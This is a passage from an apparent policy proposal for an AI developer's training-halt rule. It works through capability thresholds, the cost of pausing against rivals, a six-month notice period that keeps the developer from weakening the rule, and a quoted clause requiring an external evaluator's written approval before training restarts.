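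L/(1.19 × 1.5 × 1.5) ≈ 0.37L

For an L of 40 hours, this is about 15 hours. A model stopped at 0.26L could train for three more months in this way. If each test takes a month, the three months of training would be spread over six, halving the developer's usual speed. A rival that never stopped would end the six months about 1.7 times further ahead than it began. This is a substantial disadvantage, but much easier to bear than a complete halt of the same length. To go beyond 0.37L, the developer would need safeguards good enough to justify a higher limit.

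The developer also has to protect the rule from its own later decisions. At the assumed growth rate, a model takes four months to go from the warning level of 0.11L to the halt threshold. If the developer could weaken the rule at four months' notice or less, it could respond to a warning by removing the halt requirement before the model reached the threshold. Requiring six months' notice prevents this, as long as no weakening can take effect during a halt. The developer can write the notice period into its contract with the evaluator, so that breaking it has legal consequences.

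The clause contains no exception for competition. Such an exception would let the developer escape the rule whenever a rival moved ahead, which is when it would most want to. The developer can reduce its competitive disadvantage by inviting rivals to adopt the same rule, but it accepts that they may refuse. The rule's fourth clause reads: "Within two weeks of a halt, the evaluator will publish the reason and list what we must do before restarting. After a security violation, we will find and fix the cause or, if it remains uncertain, every plausible cause. The evaluator will test the remedy with attacks our staff have not seen, and work will return in stages, starting with tasks that need no tools. After a capability halt, the evaluator will retest the model once with different tasks. If it scores below 0.22L, normal training may resume. Otherwise we will train for one month at a time and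 stop during each test, and we will not begin another month above 0.37L unless the evaluator agrees that new safeguards justify a higher limit. Every restart needs the evaluator's written approval. It must answer a complete request within 30 days, but the halt continues until it does. We may tighten this rule at any time. We may weaken it only after six months' public notice, and never during a halt."
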